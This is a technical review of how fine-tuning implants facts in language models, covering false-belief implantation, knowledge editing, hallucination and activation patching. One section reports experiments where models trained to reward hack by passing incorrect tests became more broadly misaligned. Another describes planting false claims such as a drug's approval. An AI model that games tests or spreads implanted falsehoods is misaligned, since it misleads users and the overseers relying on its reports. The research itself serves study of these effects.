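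### A fact and a broad bias can arrive together

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the generated documents alone, it brought up the new claim where it did not belong. One false claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. A model trained on this claim could mention Relyvrio when asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases in general.

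This fits the traces that narrow training leaves on unrelated text, and mixing in web documents again weakened the effect.

The researchers also put a fixed tag at the start of each generated document. They left the tag out of the training objective, so the model learned to predict the subject after the tag without learning to write the tag. Ordinary conversations don't contain the tag, so the model is less likely to raise the subject in them. Together, the tag and the web text greatly reduced the unprompted mentions without weakening the belief much. The final models still mentioned their subjects slightly more often than the original model did.

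The models could also sometimes name the subject of their training when told that they had learned something false, but they did so about as often when told that they had learned something true. Training had made them more likely to bring up the subject, which is different from marking it as false.

So fine-tuning can teach a model both a fact and a general habit. These models learned a specific fact that they could use and a broad tendency to talk about it from the same training, and changing the training data reduced the tendency without removing the fact.

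### When an implanted belief does not guide later learning

All the tests so far examine a finished model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in its grading. Models that learn to hack rewards can become broadly misaligned, but a training prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this.

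The researchers tried to achieve the same effect beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate.

Next, they rewarded the model for passing incorrect tests on 103 coding problems, which made cheating the easy way to succeed. The model became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The belief did not work like the prompt, which let models learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. Models trained with the prompt scored about the same as those that never learned to cheat.

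Training on documents could affect what models learned later when the documents created a new association. In a control experiment, the researchers used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that then learned to reward hack adopted those stances. They conclude that training on documents can add an association but does not easily break an existing one, such as the one between cheating and bad character.

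This seriously limits what the belief tests can establish, but the limit may not apply equally to facts. The claim here was about what is acceptable, and the documents may also have strengthened the association they were meant to remove. Teaching a model that Australia's capital is Sydney instead of Canberra also means overriding something it has learned, but that fact has far fewer connections to the rest of the model's behaviour.

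### Recalling a fact without being able to use it

Most fine-tuning uses much plainer data than these documents. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six models new facts from biomedical and academic databases through simple questions and answers. Before training, the models answered at most 6 percent of these questions correctly.

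In one example, the training questions were which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo, so the model had to combine the two facts to answer it. The table shows results after training on 1,000 biomedical facts, including results for an intervention called self-patching.

| Accuracy (percent) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
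|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of single facts | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Chaining two facts | 7.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| Chaining, with written reasoning | 13.2 | 39.0 | Not reported |
| Chaining, with an unrelated patch | 15.0 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
| Chaining, with the best self-patch | 44.0 | 50.4 | 40.4 |

The models had memorised the facts almost perfectly but could rarely combine them. Part of the difficulty probably doesn't come from fine-tuning, since small models often struggle with two-step questions about well-known facts too. The fine-tuned models did much better on questions that asked for an item shared by two facts, where they had already practised the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 79.3 percent of those correctly.

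Self-patching tests whether the missing information is already somewhere in the model. The researchers run the two-step question and record the residual stream at the word "embryo" after one layer. They then run the same question again, insert the recorded vector at the same word but after a different layer, and let the remaining layers run. They repeat this for every pair of layers. Because every vector comes from the model being tested, the patch can't bring in information from another model, a problem that complicates many patching results.

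The most useful vectors came from two groups of layers, one early and one late, and they helped when moved into the middle layers. The late group may help because the model must identify the gene before it can look up the drug. If the gene becomes available only near the end, too few layers remain for the lookup, and moving the vector to an earlier layer leaves more. This doesn't explain the early group, whose information was already available in time. Dai and colleagues propose more broadly that training stores facts where they are easy to recall but does not route them into the middle layers that carry out the reasoning.

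The self-patching scores are best read as an upper limit, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and a 28-layer model has 784 pairs. The unrelated patch, which used the vector from another question, was tried only once per layer, so the comparison favours self-patching. The researchers also ran a check using the vector from the original training question, which provides better evidence. The same pairs of layers tended to work, with a correlation of 0.80, which suggests that the vector carries the learned fact.

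They also turned the idea into a training method that needs no patching afterwards. It adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = answer loss + λ × ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²

Here h(middle) and h(late) are the activations at the entity's tokens halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and λ sets the strength of the new term. Training treats h(late) as fixed, so the term pulls h(middle) towards h(late).

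| Model | Chaining, ordinary training (percent) | Chaining, with the added term (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 15.7 |

Recall stayed at about 98 percent or above. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the entity did not help in Qwen2.5-3B, so it matters where the term is applied. This is the strongest evidence for the routing account, because the researchers fixed the layers in advance instead of picking the best result for each question. But the trained models still got more than four-fifths of the two-step questions wrong, so routing between these two layers is at most part of the problem.

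The type of fine-tuning also matters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the researchers taught the facts for one question at a time, the model could chain them in 33 percent of cases after LoRA and 59 percent after full fine-tuning. The two LLaMA models stayed near 30 percent with either method.

### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model can fail to state a fact because of how the question ends. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning by training in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on the capitals of invented countries written only as plain statements. Another copy trained on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and short labels. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical statements about new countries.

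| Prompt about a new country | First stage: statements only (percent correct) | First stage: five forms (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had seen only the first of these prompts in training. They had learned the new capitals equally well, but one could not produce any capital after a hyphen and a colon. Earlier training on other forms helped, even when it used currencies or incorrect capitals, but four times as much training on the statements did not.

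The researchers traced the failure to the activation just before the answer. Replacing it with the activation from the plain statement raised accuracy on the hyphenated prompt from 0 to 96.3 percent. That result alone is inconclusive, because the replacement may already have contained the country's capital. But adding a single direction, the same for every country, raised accuracy to 92.1 percent. One direction cannot contain hundreds of capitals, so the model must already have contained the facts. A direction taken from a model trained on birth years worked almost as well.

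This complicates the contrast between facts and filters because the statement-only model had learned specific facts but lacked a general way to retrieve them, which one vector supplied. In such a case, the vector changes many answers at once by making stored facts retrievable, so its broad effect is not evidence that fine-tuning taught only a style of response.

What a model knew before fine-tuning also affects how widely it applies what it learns. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave arbitrary labels to familiar groups, such as "crab" for places in Europe. They tested whether a model that had learned the label for Paris would also apply it to Munich. Across 11 models and 70 relations, models extended labels in this way more often when a simple linear readout could recover the original relation, here the continent, before fine-tuning.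 The model's accuracy in recalling the relation did not explain the difference.

### Almost any layer can learn a new fact

If facts were stored in one particular part of the network, training other parts should fail to change them. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tests this directly on LLaMA3-8B. The researchers selected five overlapping parts of each of the model's 32 layers, such as the whole layer, its attention or its MLP, and trained each of these 160 locations separately on the same 1,000 facts.

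The model learned the new answers almost perfectly at nearly every training location, but its accuracy on reworded questions varied by layer. Accuracy was highest for training in layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle of the network and reached a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training in the later layers did less harm to the model's other abilities.

The training schedule matters too. Earlier editing studies often trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly, as ordinary fine-tuning does, raised one method's success on LLaMA3-8B from 75.3 to 99.7 percent, and from 67.2 to 91.8 percent on reworded questions. These scores measure whether the model gives the new answer, not whether it can use the fact as Slocum and colleagues require.

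In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a six-block transformer with 31 million parameters entirely on artificial facts, so they knew everything it had learned. They could change one fact by training only the attention or only the MLP of a single block.

Facts that depended on the changed one almost never changed with it. Some of the training data followed the pattern "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". After the researchers changed a person's employer, the person's home city stayed the same. The model had probably stored the implied facts separately without learning how they were connected, since it could store facts about a third fewer people when the data included them.

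In the same work, the researchers tried to make the model give one fixed answer for an entire relation, as if every person worked at the same company. A filter near the output could do this without changing any stored facts. But the change was hard to make, and accuracy on everything else fell to between 70 and 80 percent, which is unexpected on the filter view.

The result was different on another dataset, where one relation always determined a second. Full fine-tuning on the first relation left the second almost unchanged. The researchers take this as a sign that training had changed the output without removing the original information. Whether fine-tuning produces a filter-like solution therefore depends on the data, even in a tiny model.

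### Where a model retrieves its new facts

Training a chosen layer shows where a fact can be stored, but not where ordinary fine-tuning stores it. To study this, Nief and colleagues chose whether the base model's weights or the fine-tuned weights processed each token. Unlike activation patching, this method doesn't overwrite what the model has already computed, so a change in the answer comes from the switched weights.

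They taught four models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters, which actors had appeared together in 1,000 invented films. The test sentences had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". Two positions turned out to matter:

- At the first actor's name, the fine-tuned weights can add information about the co-star, which later tokens then pick up. The researchers call this enrichment.
- At the last token before the answer, the fine-tuned weights can look up the co-star even if the base model processed the name. They call this recall.

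Using the fine-tuned weights at both positions nearly restored the full model's performance. Using them everywhere except those positions brought accuracy close to zero. In some models and sentences, one position was enough. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama 3, while GPT-2 XL relied more on enrichment. An answer counted as correct if it was among the five most likely next tokens, which is a looser standard than ordinary accuracy.

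The recall route runs mainly through the last quarter of the layers and depends on earlier training with sentences of the same form. This dependence matches Jang and colleagues' finding that learning a fact is separate from learning to retrieve it.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they overwrote real knowledge by shuffling the casts of existing films, and a weaker version of it when they trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films. A change in the late layers can therefore be as specific as one actor's co-star. If stitching traced the answer "Sydney" to the last quarter of a network, those layers might be distorting every answer about capitals, or they might just be where the model retrieves the new fact about Australia.

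## Does learning new facts damage other answers?

Teaching a model new facts can make it answer wrongly about facts it already knew. A drop in scores on unrelated questions, which is common after unlearning, therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning has taught a filter. The new facts may have disturbed others stored in the same weights, or the model may have learned to answer even when it doesn't know, which is much closer to a filter. The evidence favours disturbance when a model loses facts it knew, and a learned habit of guessing when it invents answers about things it never knew.

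### Accuracy rises, then falls

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, established the effect in one of Google's PaLM 2 models. They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts outside the training data. Its accuracy, in percent, closely followed

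accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned to answer. The model learned unknown facts more slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 8,000 known facts, which it had recalled correctly with every prompt, and 8,000 unknown ones. They held out other known facts for testing.

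| Final accuracy (percent) | Trained on known and unknown facts | Trained on known facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the training data | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Unknown facts in the training data | 94.6 | Not trained |
| Held-out known facts | 78.0 | 95.8 |

Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 percent within the first two passes through the data, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off after that. The control trained only on known facts had no such drop, so the new facts caused the loss. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below their controls.

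Accuracy fell more on facts that the small model had recalled less reliably, from about 64 to 43 percent. The control, training on well-known facts alone, also cut accuracy on facts that the model had recalled only occasionally, from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent.

### Interference or learned guessing?

According to the interference account, the model stores new facts in weights that also store old facts. If so, learning new facts should do the most damage to old facts about subjects that the model represents similarly to the new facts' subjects.

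Training rewards an answer to every question, including those the model can't answer from memory. According to the guessing account, the model may therefore learn to produce plausible answers without using the facts it has stored. In its simplest form, this account predicts similar damage from any unknown facts, whatever their subjects.

Gekhman and colleagues favoured learned guessing as the explanation because accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could harm answers about who founded a company. But the coefficient for unknown facts was only −3.0 on those questions, compared with −8.3 on the trained kinds, and interference would also be expected to do less harm on less similar questions.

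Kaplan and colleagues tested the accounts by teaching the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by about 4.

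Replacing parts of the names with fragments of code gave intermediate results. The table shows the loss after 10,000 new facts.

| Invented places | Cosine similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two code fragments | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one code fragment | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 |

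These results rule out a guessing habit that applies equally to all questions. They also count against a simple shortage of storage, since a million codes did little harm. But the model could have learned a narrower habit of guessing whenever it sees something that looks like a place name, and that habit would also spread to similar names. A further test could distinguish this habit from interference: if interference is the cause, the wrong answers about Milan should match the countries of the invented places most similar to it.

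### How one fact could disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues' explanation applies to stored facts the same training-step arithmetic that helps explain why narrow training spreads. Let k be the vector that represents a subject and u the output direction of an answer. Learning a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(new) · k(old)]

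where ū is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. The second bracket is the familiar overlap between inputs, while the first determines which answers gain. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece. The model forgets Milan's country when many such pushes outweigh Italy's lead.

This theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It predicts that the risk grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. But the cosine similarities in the table cannot be the right measure of that overlap. If they were, a million codes would score about 200,000 (1,000,000 × 0.45²) and 10,000 name-like places about 5,000 (10,000 × 0.71²), so the codes should have done more damage, but they did less. Much of the measured similarity may come from features that all the inputs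 share and that don't cause forgetting.

### Preventing the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to train only the attention weights. The model still learned the question format and kept 93.1 percent of the held-out facts, but it learned only 1 percent of the unknown ones, so this remedy is useful only to a developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts. It also may not work for larger models, since an appendix states that training all the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, which conflicts with the main result. Training only the MLPs gave almost the same results as training everything.

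The second remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on both sets, penalising it when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The final model correctly answered questions on 93.4 percent of the unknown facts and 90.8 percent of the held-out ones. Penalising changes to the weights instead, or using LoRA, left accuracy on the held-out facts between 80 and 84 percent.

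In the experiment with invented places, the researchers also measured how far the vectors for held-out subjects moved at layer 14 of 28, using one minus cosine similarity. The shift was about 5 percent after the model learned the task. It grew to about 11 percent as the model learned name-like places, but stayed near 5 percent with codes or self-distillation. The disturbance therefore reached the middle of the network, well before the last fifth of the layers.

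The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data from Alpaca. During ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on 229 factual questions peaked at 86.9 percent and then fell to 79.5 percent, compared with 85.2 percent after self-distillation. The original model scored about 82 percent, so ordinary fine-tuning resulted in only about six fewer correct answers.

### Which mixtures do most harm?

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more closely by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on generated biographies of 2,000 of these people, then used 1,000 of them for fine-tuning questions and reserved the other 1,000 for testing. They used facts about the remaining 1,000 people as the unknown facts.

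When the training examples for one attribute, such as birth year, used unknown people instead of known ones, accuracy on that attribute fell from 54.0 to 24.9 percent, averaged over the four attributes. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only 1.5 points, probably because the training data still included known people for those attributes. On a separate set of real-world questions, accuracy fell from 19.9 to 16.4 percent.

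The researchers then varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute from 5 to 100 percent. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training data, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, accuracy fell sharply even with few unknown ones. A small set of entirely new facts can reduce accuracy more than a larger mixture of new and known ones. The comparison is imperfect because removing the known facts also removes practice at answering that kind of question from memory.

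Fine-tuning on unknown facts also weakened the model's attention to the person's name, measured in layers 12 to 24 of 28 when the model was about to give the answer. More unknown facts meant less attention to the name and more errors. Penalising changes in the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors, which suggests that attention plays a causal role. But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further, so weaker attention cannot fully explain the errors.

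Reintroducing known facts at the end of training largely repaired the damage. The researchers trained the model only on unknown facts first, then on known facts, which made up 20 percent of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same data together. The people in the test questions did not appear in this final stage, so the model must have kept many of the facts it had stopped producing. New facts may therefore interfere with retrieving old ones without erasing them.

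The harm also spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. In a test on reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words. This fits interference between similar inputs better than a general tendency to guess, although such a tendency can also become tied to particular wording.

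### Guessing about things the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model previously answered the question correctly. Elsewhere, the word usually covers any invented claim, including claims about subjects the model never knew. Learned guessing is better supported as an explanation for errors about those unknown subjects.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those examples say "I don't know", the model can learn to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent,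 and longer training did not reduce it. But the model answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so although it made fewer errors, its correct answers fell from 43.0 to about 36 percent of the full set.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) removed claims from 3,468 training conversations if the base model, Qwen3-4B, could not recall them consistently. When the fine-tuned model was asked for biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims supported by a fact check rose from 36.0 to 56.2 percent, but the number of supported claims fell by half and refusals rose from 4 to 252. Some of this caution came directly from the training data, because removing claims could turn a response into a refusal. However, an earlier method that removes claims the model considers improbable raised the supported share to 45.1 percent with only three refusals. Training a model to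 state things it doesn't know therefore seems to encourage guessing.

A fine-tuned model may still distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset, and it then invented answers to unanswerable questions more often. Linear probes trained on the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. Training the model for 60 steps on when to refuse restored much of its honesty. This resembles a filter over intact knowledge, but the probes worked in every layer tested, so they do not show where the change occurred.

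### Why later fine-tuning can erase an edit

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, used 80 prompts to compare how direct weight editing and fine-tuning change activations in three models. Edits caused small changes that began mainly at the first edited layer. Fine-tuning caused larger changes across the whole network, in directions nearly perpendicular to those of the edits. The starting point of an edit's changes helps locate the edit, because the layers below it keep the same weights and inputs. Fine-tuning that changes every layer leaves no such starting point.

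The researchers then fine-tuned edited models on commonsense reasoning questions. Across 254 configurations, the edits generally became less reliable, but the size of the drop varied widely. The table shows the share of edits that worked on one benchmark. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both change MLP weights, but AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect existing knowledge.

| Model and edits | Before fine-tuning (percent) | After LoRA (percent) | After full fine-tuning (percent) |
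|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |
| GPT2-XL, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| GPT-J, 1,000 with AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J, 1,000 with MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |

An edit can fail even if later training doesn't change the edited layers. On another benchmark, training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 reduced the success rate of 1,000 edits from about 100 to 60.3 percent. Layers below an edit can change the input to the edited layers, and layers above can change how the model uses their output. Cheng and colleagues also report that more edits, 90.6 percent, still worked after training every layer, but this comparison may mix two models, because their main results list that figure for GPT2-XL and give 49 to 57 percent for Llama 2.

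Edits are also more fragile than facts from a model's original training. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) gave edited versions of Llama3-8B ordinary instruction training. Afterward, the models retained only 37.4 percent of the facts written with ROME, which edits a single layer, compared with 82.4 percent of their original facts. Most of the loss of original facts came from the editing itself, which had reduced them from 100 to about 80 percent before the training. So a small change in activations can still damage other knowledge.

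When an edit was lost, the old answer usually did not return. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to output Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised Apple's probability to 99.2 percent. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated text, the most likely answer was Intel, at 24.7 percent. Microsoft, the correct answer and the original model's top answer, was not among the top three. If the edit had only hidden an intact fact from the output, removing the edit should have restored Microsoft. The edit probably damaged the original association, although the later fine-tuning may have contributed.

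## Which experiments tell a filter from a changed fact?

A drop in accuracy on other questions can have several causes, so researchers need separate tests for how broad a change is, where in the model it occurred and what happened to the old knowledge. The procedure below has a step for each, and the table marks which parts are published methods and which are new proposals.

| Step | What to do | Published or proposed |
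|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Ask questions at growing distances from the trained fact | Published kinds of test, proposed set of questions |
| 1. Scope | Train a matched model on a different false fact | Proposed, adapting a control used by Nief and colleagues |
| 1. Scope | Remove the average activation difference | Published method, proposed use |
| 2. Site | Patch in both directions, with controls | Published |
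| 3. Stored knowledge | Compare probes, lenses and patching | Published |
| 3. Stored knowledge | Retrain on other capitals, then ask about Australia | Proposed, adapting the birthday test for unlearned models |

### Step 1: how far does the change reach?

A researcher would collect questions that the base model answers correctly, then ask both the Sydney model and the Canberra model, which was trained the same way but on the true answer. The questions should become gradually less related to the trained fact.

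| Questions | Example | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| The trained question, reworded | Name the Australian capital. | Whether the model memorised one wording |
| Implications | Where does Australia's parliament sit? | Whether the model uses the new fact |
| Other facts about the subject | What is Australia's currency? | Whether the change spreads to Australia in general |
| Capitals that are their country's largest city | What is the capital of France? | A habit of giving wrong capitals |
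| Capitals that are not | What is the capital of Turkey? | A rule that the largest city is the capital |
| Unrelated questions | What is 7 + 5? | A habit of giving wrong answers |

The Turkish question tests whether the model has learned that the largest city is always the capital. The training examples could teach this rule because Sydney is usually counted as Australia's largest city. A model that learned it would answer "Istanbul" instead of "Ankara" for Turkey. The French question can't detect the rule because Paris is both France's largest city and its capital.

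Each group needs enough questions to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 100 questions per group, the 95 percent margin of error on a rate can reach 10 percentage points, as Sharma and Trivedi note for their refusal tests. A three-point gap between the Sydney and Canberra models would then be weak evidence of a real difference.

### A matched model with a different fact

The Canberra model shows what this training does when the answers are true, but the researcher can't use it to distinguish learning about Sydney from learning to give a false answer. To do that, the researcher can train a third model to say that Canada's capital is Toronto (it is Ottawa), using the same sentence forms, number of examples and settings.

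| Where a change appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Sydney, Toronto and Canberra models | The format, or the subject of capitals |
| Sydney and Toronto models only | A habit or rule that gives false answers |
| Sydney and Canberra models only | Training on Australia |
| Sydney model only | The false fact itself |

Nief and colleagues used a control of this kind to find where models retrieve new facts about films. It relies on the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't complete the sentence when Cage's name comes first. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and a second model on both orders, then tested both models on the order that only the second had seen. Both had practised the same kind of sentence, but only the second had learned the tested fact.

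Moving most of the attention weights between these two models made little difference. When the researchers moved weights into the original model, which had no practice with such sentences, retrieval at the last token also needed attention weights trained on the sentence form. Without the matched model, they could have mistaken practice with the sentence form for knowledge of the films.

A change that appears only in the Sydney model could be an accident of one training run, so the researcher should train each model several times with different random seeds. Two models can also learn the same habit through different internal directions, as Wang, Engels and colleagues found when vectors for the same function differed between seeds. The researcher should therefore compare the models' answers before comparing their activations.

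### Removing the average difference

Narrow fine-tuning often adds a similar vector to the activations on every text. If this vector causes the errors about other countries, removing it should correct them, and the researcher can check whether "Sydney" survives. Let h be the Sydney model's activation at some layer and token, and b the base model's activation at the same place. Let u be the direction of the average difference between a fine-tuned model and the base model on unrelated text, scaled to length 1. The corrected activation is

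h′ = h − [u · (h − b)]u

If h − b is (3, 1) and u is (1, 0), the correction removes the change along u, which is (3, 0), and leaves a difference of (0, 1).

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses this method to test whether the vector is a form of overfitting. The paper explains that random directions make a poor control because the model may hardly use them, in which case removing them does almost nothing. The researchers instead used 64 directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text, and averaged the results. In Gemma 3 1B even these controls did some harm, probably because fine-tuning had moved the model's activations so far that any partial return to the base model disrupted it.

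For the Sydney model, a useful variation is to take u from the Toronto model. That direction may contain a shared format or habit, but it should contain little about Sydney. There are three main outcomes:

- If the errors about other countries disappear and "Sydney" remains, the new fact does not depend on the shared habit.
- If both disappear, the result is ambiguous. One mechanism may produce both, or the removal may have damaged the model's recall of capitals.
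- If both remain, later layers may have rebuilt the habit, or the habit may not show up on unrelated text. The researcher can recalculate u from questions about other capitals.

A surviving fact is therefore more informative than a lost one.

### Step 2: where does the change sit?

To locate the change, the researcher patches activations between the base model and the Sydney model. Copying the Sydney model's activations into the base model tests whether they are sufficient to produce "Sydney". Copying the base model's activations into the Sydney model tests whether the changed activations are necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to explain why neither result implies the other.

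Suppose fine-tuning changed two components, A and B. In one circuit, the model says "Sydney" only if both have changed, and in the other, either change is enough. The table shows the model's answer in each circuit after the researcher patches A alone.

| Patch | Both changes needed | Either change enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney model's A into the base model | Canberra | Sydney |
| Base model's A into the Sydney model | Canberra | Sydney |

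In the first circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who patched only into the base model would wrongly conclude that A plays no part. In the second, A is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who patched only into the Sydney model would make the same mistake.

Real models often resemble the second circuit, because some attention heads take over when others stop working. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally raises the score for "Sydney" by 10 might lower the score by only 3.

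Patching between models also differs from removing a component altogether. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the two depend on different quantities:

effect of patching depends on β × δ

effect of removal depends on β × α

Here α is the component's activity in the receiving run, δ is how far the donor's activity differs from it, and β is how strongly the component affects the output. For example, an attention head that carries the word "Australia" to the end of the question might have an activity of 5 in both models. Then δ is 0, so patching the head from one model to the other has no effect, even though removing it might stop the model from giving the answer. Patching between models therefore finds what fine-tuning changed, while removal finds what the answer relies on, whether or not fine-tuning changed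 it.

### Choosing prompts, positions and controls

The two runs in a patching experiment must differ in the behaviour being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the particular leader, but not those that recognise that the answer is a country. Similarly, patching between the Sydney model's runs on Australia and Turkey would miss a habit of giving wrong capitals, because the habit is active in both runs. Patching between the two models on the same question would avoid this problem.

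*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that conclusions can also depend on how the prompt is corrupted and how the effect is measured. It recommends corrupting the prompt by replacing words with other words, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make the model behave abnormally.

The researcher should repeat the patches at several depths and at several positions: the word "Australia", the last token of the question, and all tokens together. In a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU, Sharma and Trivedi raised accuracy from 30.6 to 63.2 percent by inserting the original model's activations at every position of layer 6. Inserting them only at the last position gave 30.7 percent, so testing that position alone would have made layer 6 seem irrelevant.

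A weak patch can be misleading in a similar way. When Sharma and Trivedi moved activations halfway from the fine-tuned model towards the base model, refusals did not change. Refusals fell only once the activations had moved at least three-quarters of the way.

Random and unrelated patches show whether an effect comes from the content of the activations or just from disturbing the model. The table gives Sharma and Trivedi's results for harmful requests at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B.

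| Intervention | Refuses (percent) | Complies (percent) | Degenerate text (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Base activations for the same prompt | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| Noise as large as the difference between the models | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| The same difference, randomly rotated | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Base activations for unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Inserting unrelated activations stopped the refusals completely, but only because it made the model write gibberish. For the Sydney model, a patch that removes "Sydney" therefore counts as a reversal only if the model then gives a coherent answer.

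Another control checks whether the donor, here the base model, supplied the answer. The researcher can run the base model on "The capital of Canada is" and insert its activations into the Sydney model's run on "The capital of Australia is". If the output is "Ottawa", the patch carried the answer, and a return to "Canberra" in the main test would be little evidence that the Sydney model itself remembers it. This control adapts the shuffled-answer test that Sharma and Trivedi used on unlearned models.

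### Step 3: what happened to the old knowledge?

A probe, a lens and a patch can give different verdicts on the same fact, because each can fail in its own way.

| Method | Why it may find a fact that is not there | Why it may miss one that is |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | It follows the topic or the expected answer | Its training data did not separate truth from the answer |
| Logit lens | Related words appear because of the topic | Early layers encode the fact in a different form |
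| Causal patching | The donor or the receiving model supplies the answer | The receiving model cannot use the patched activations |

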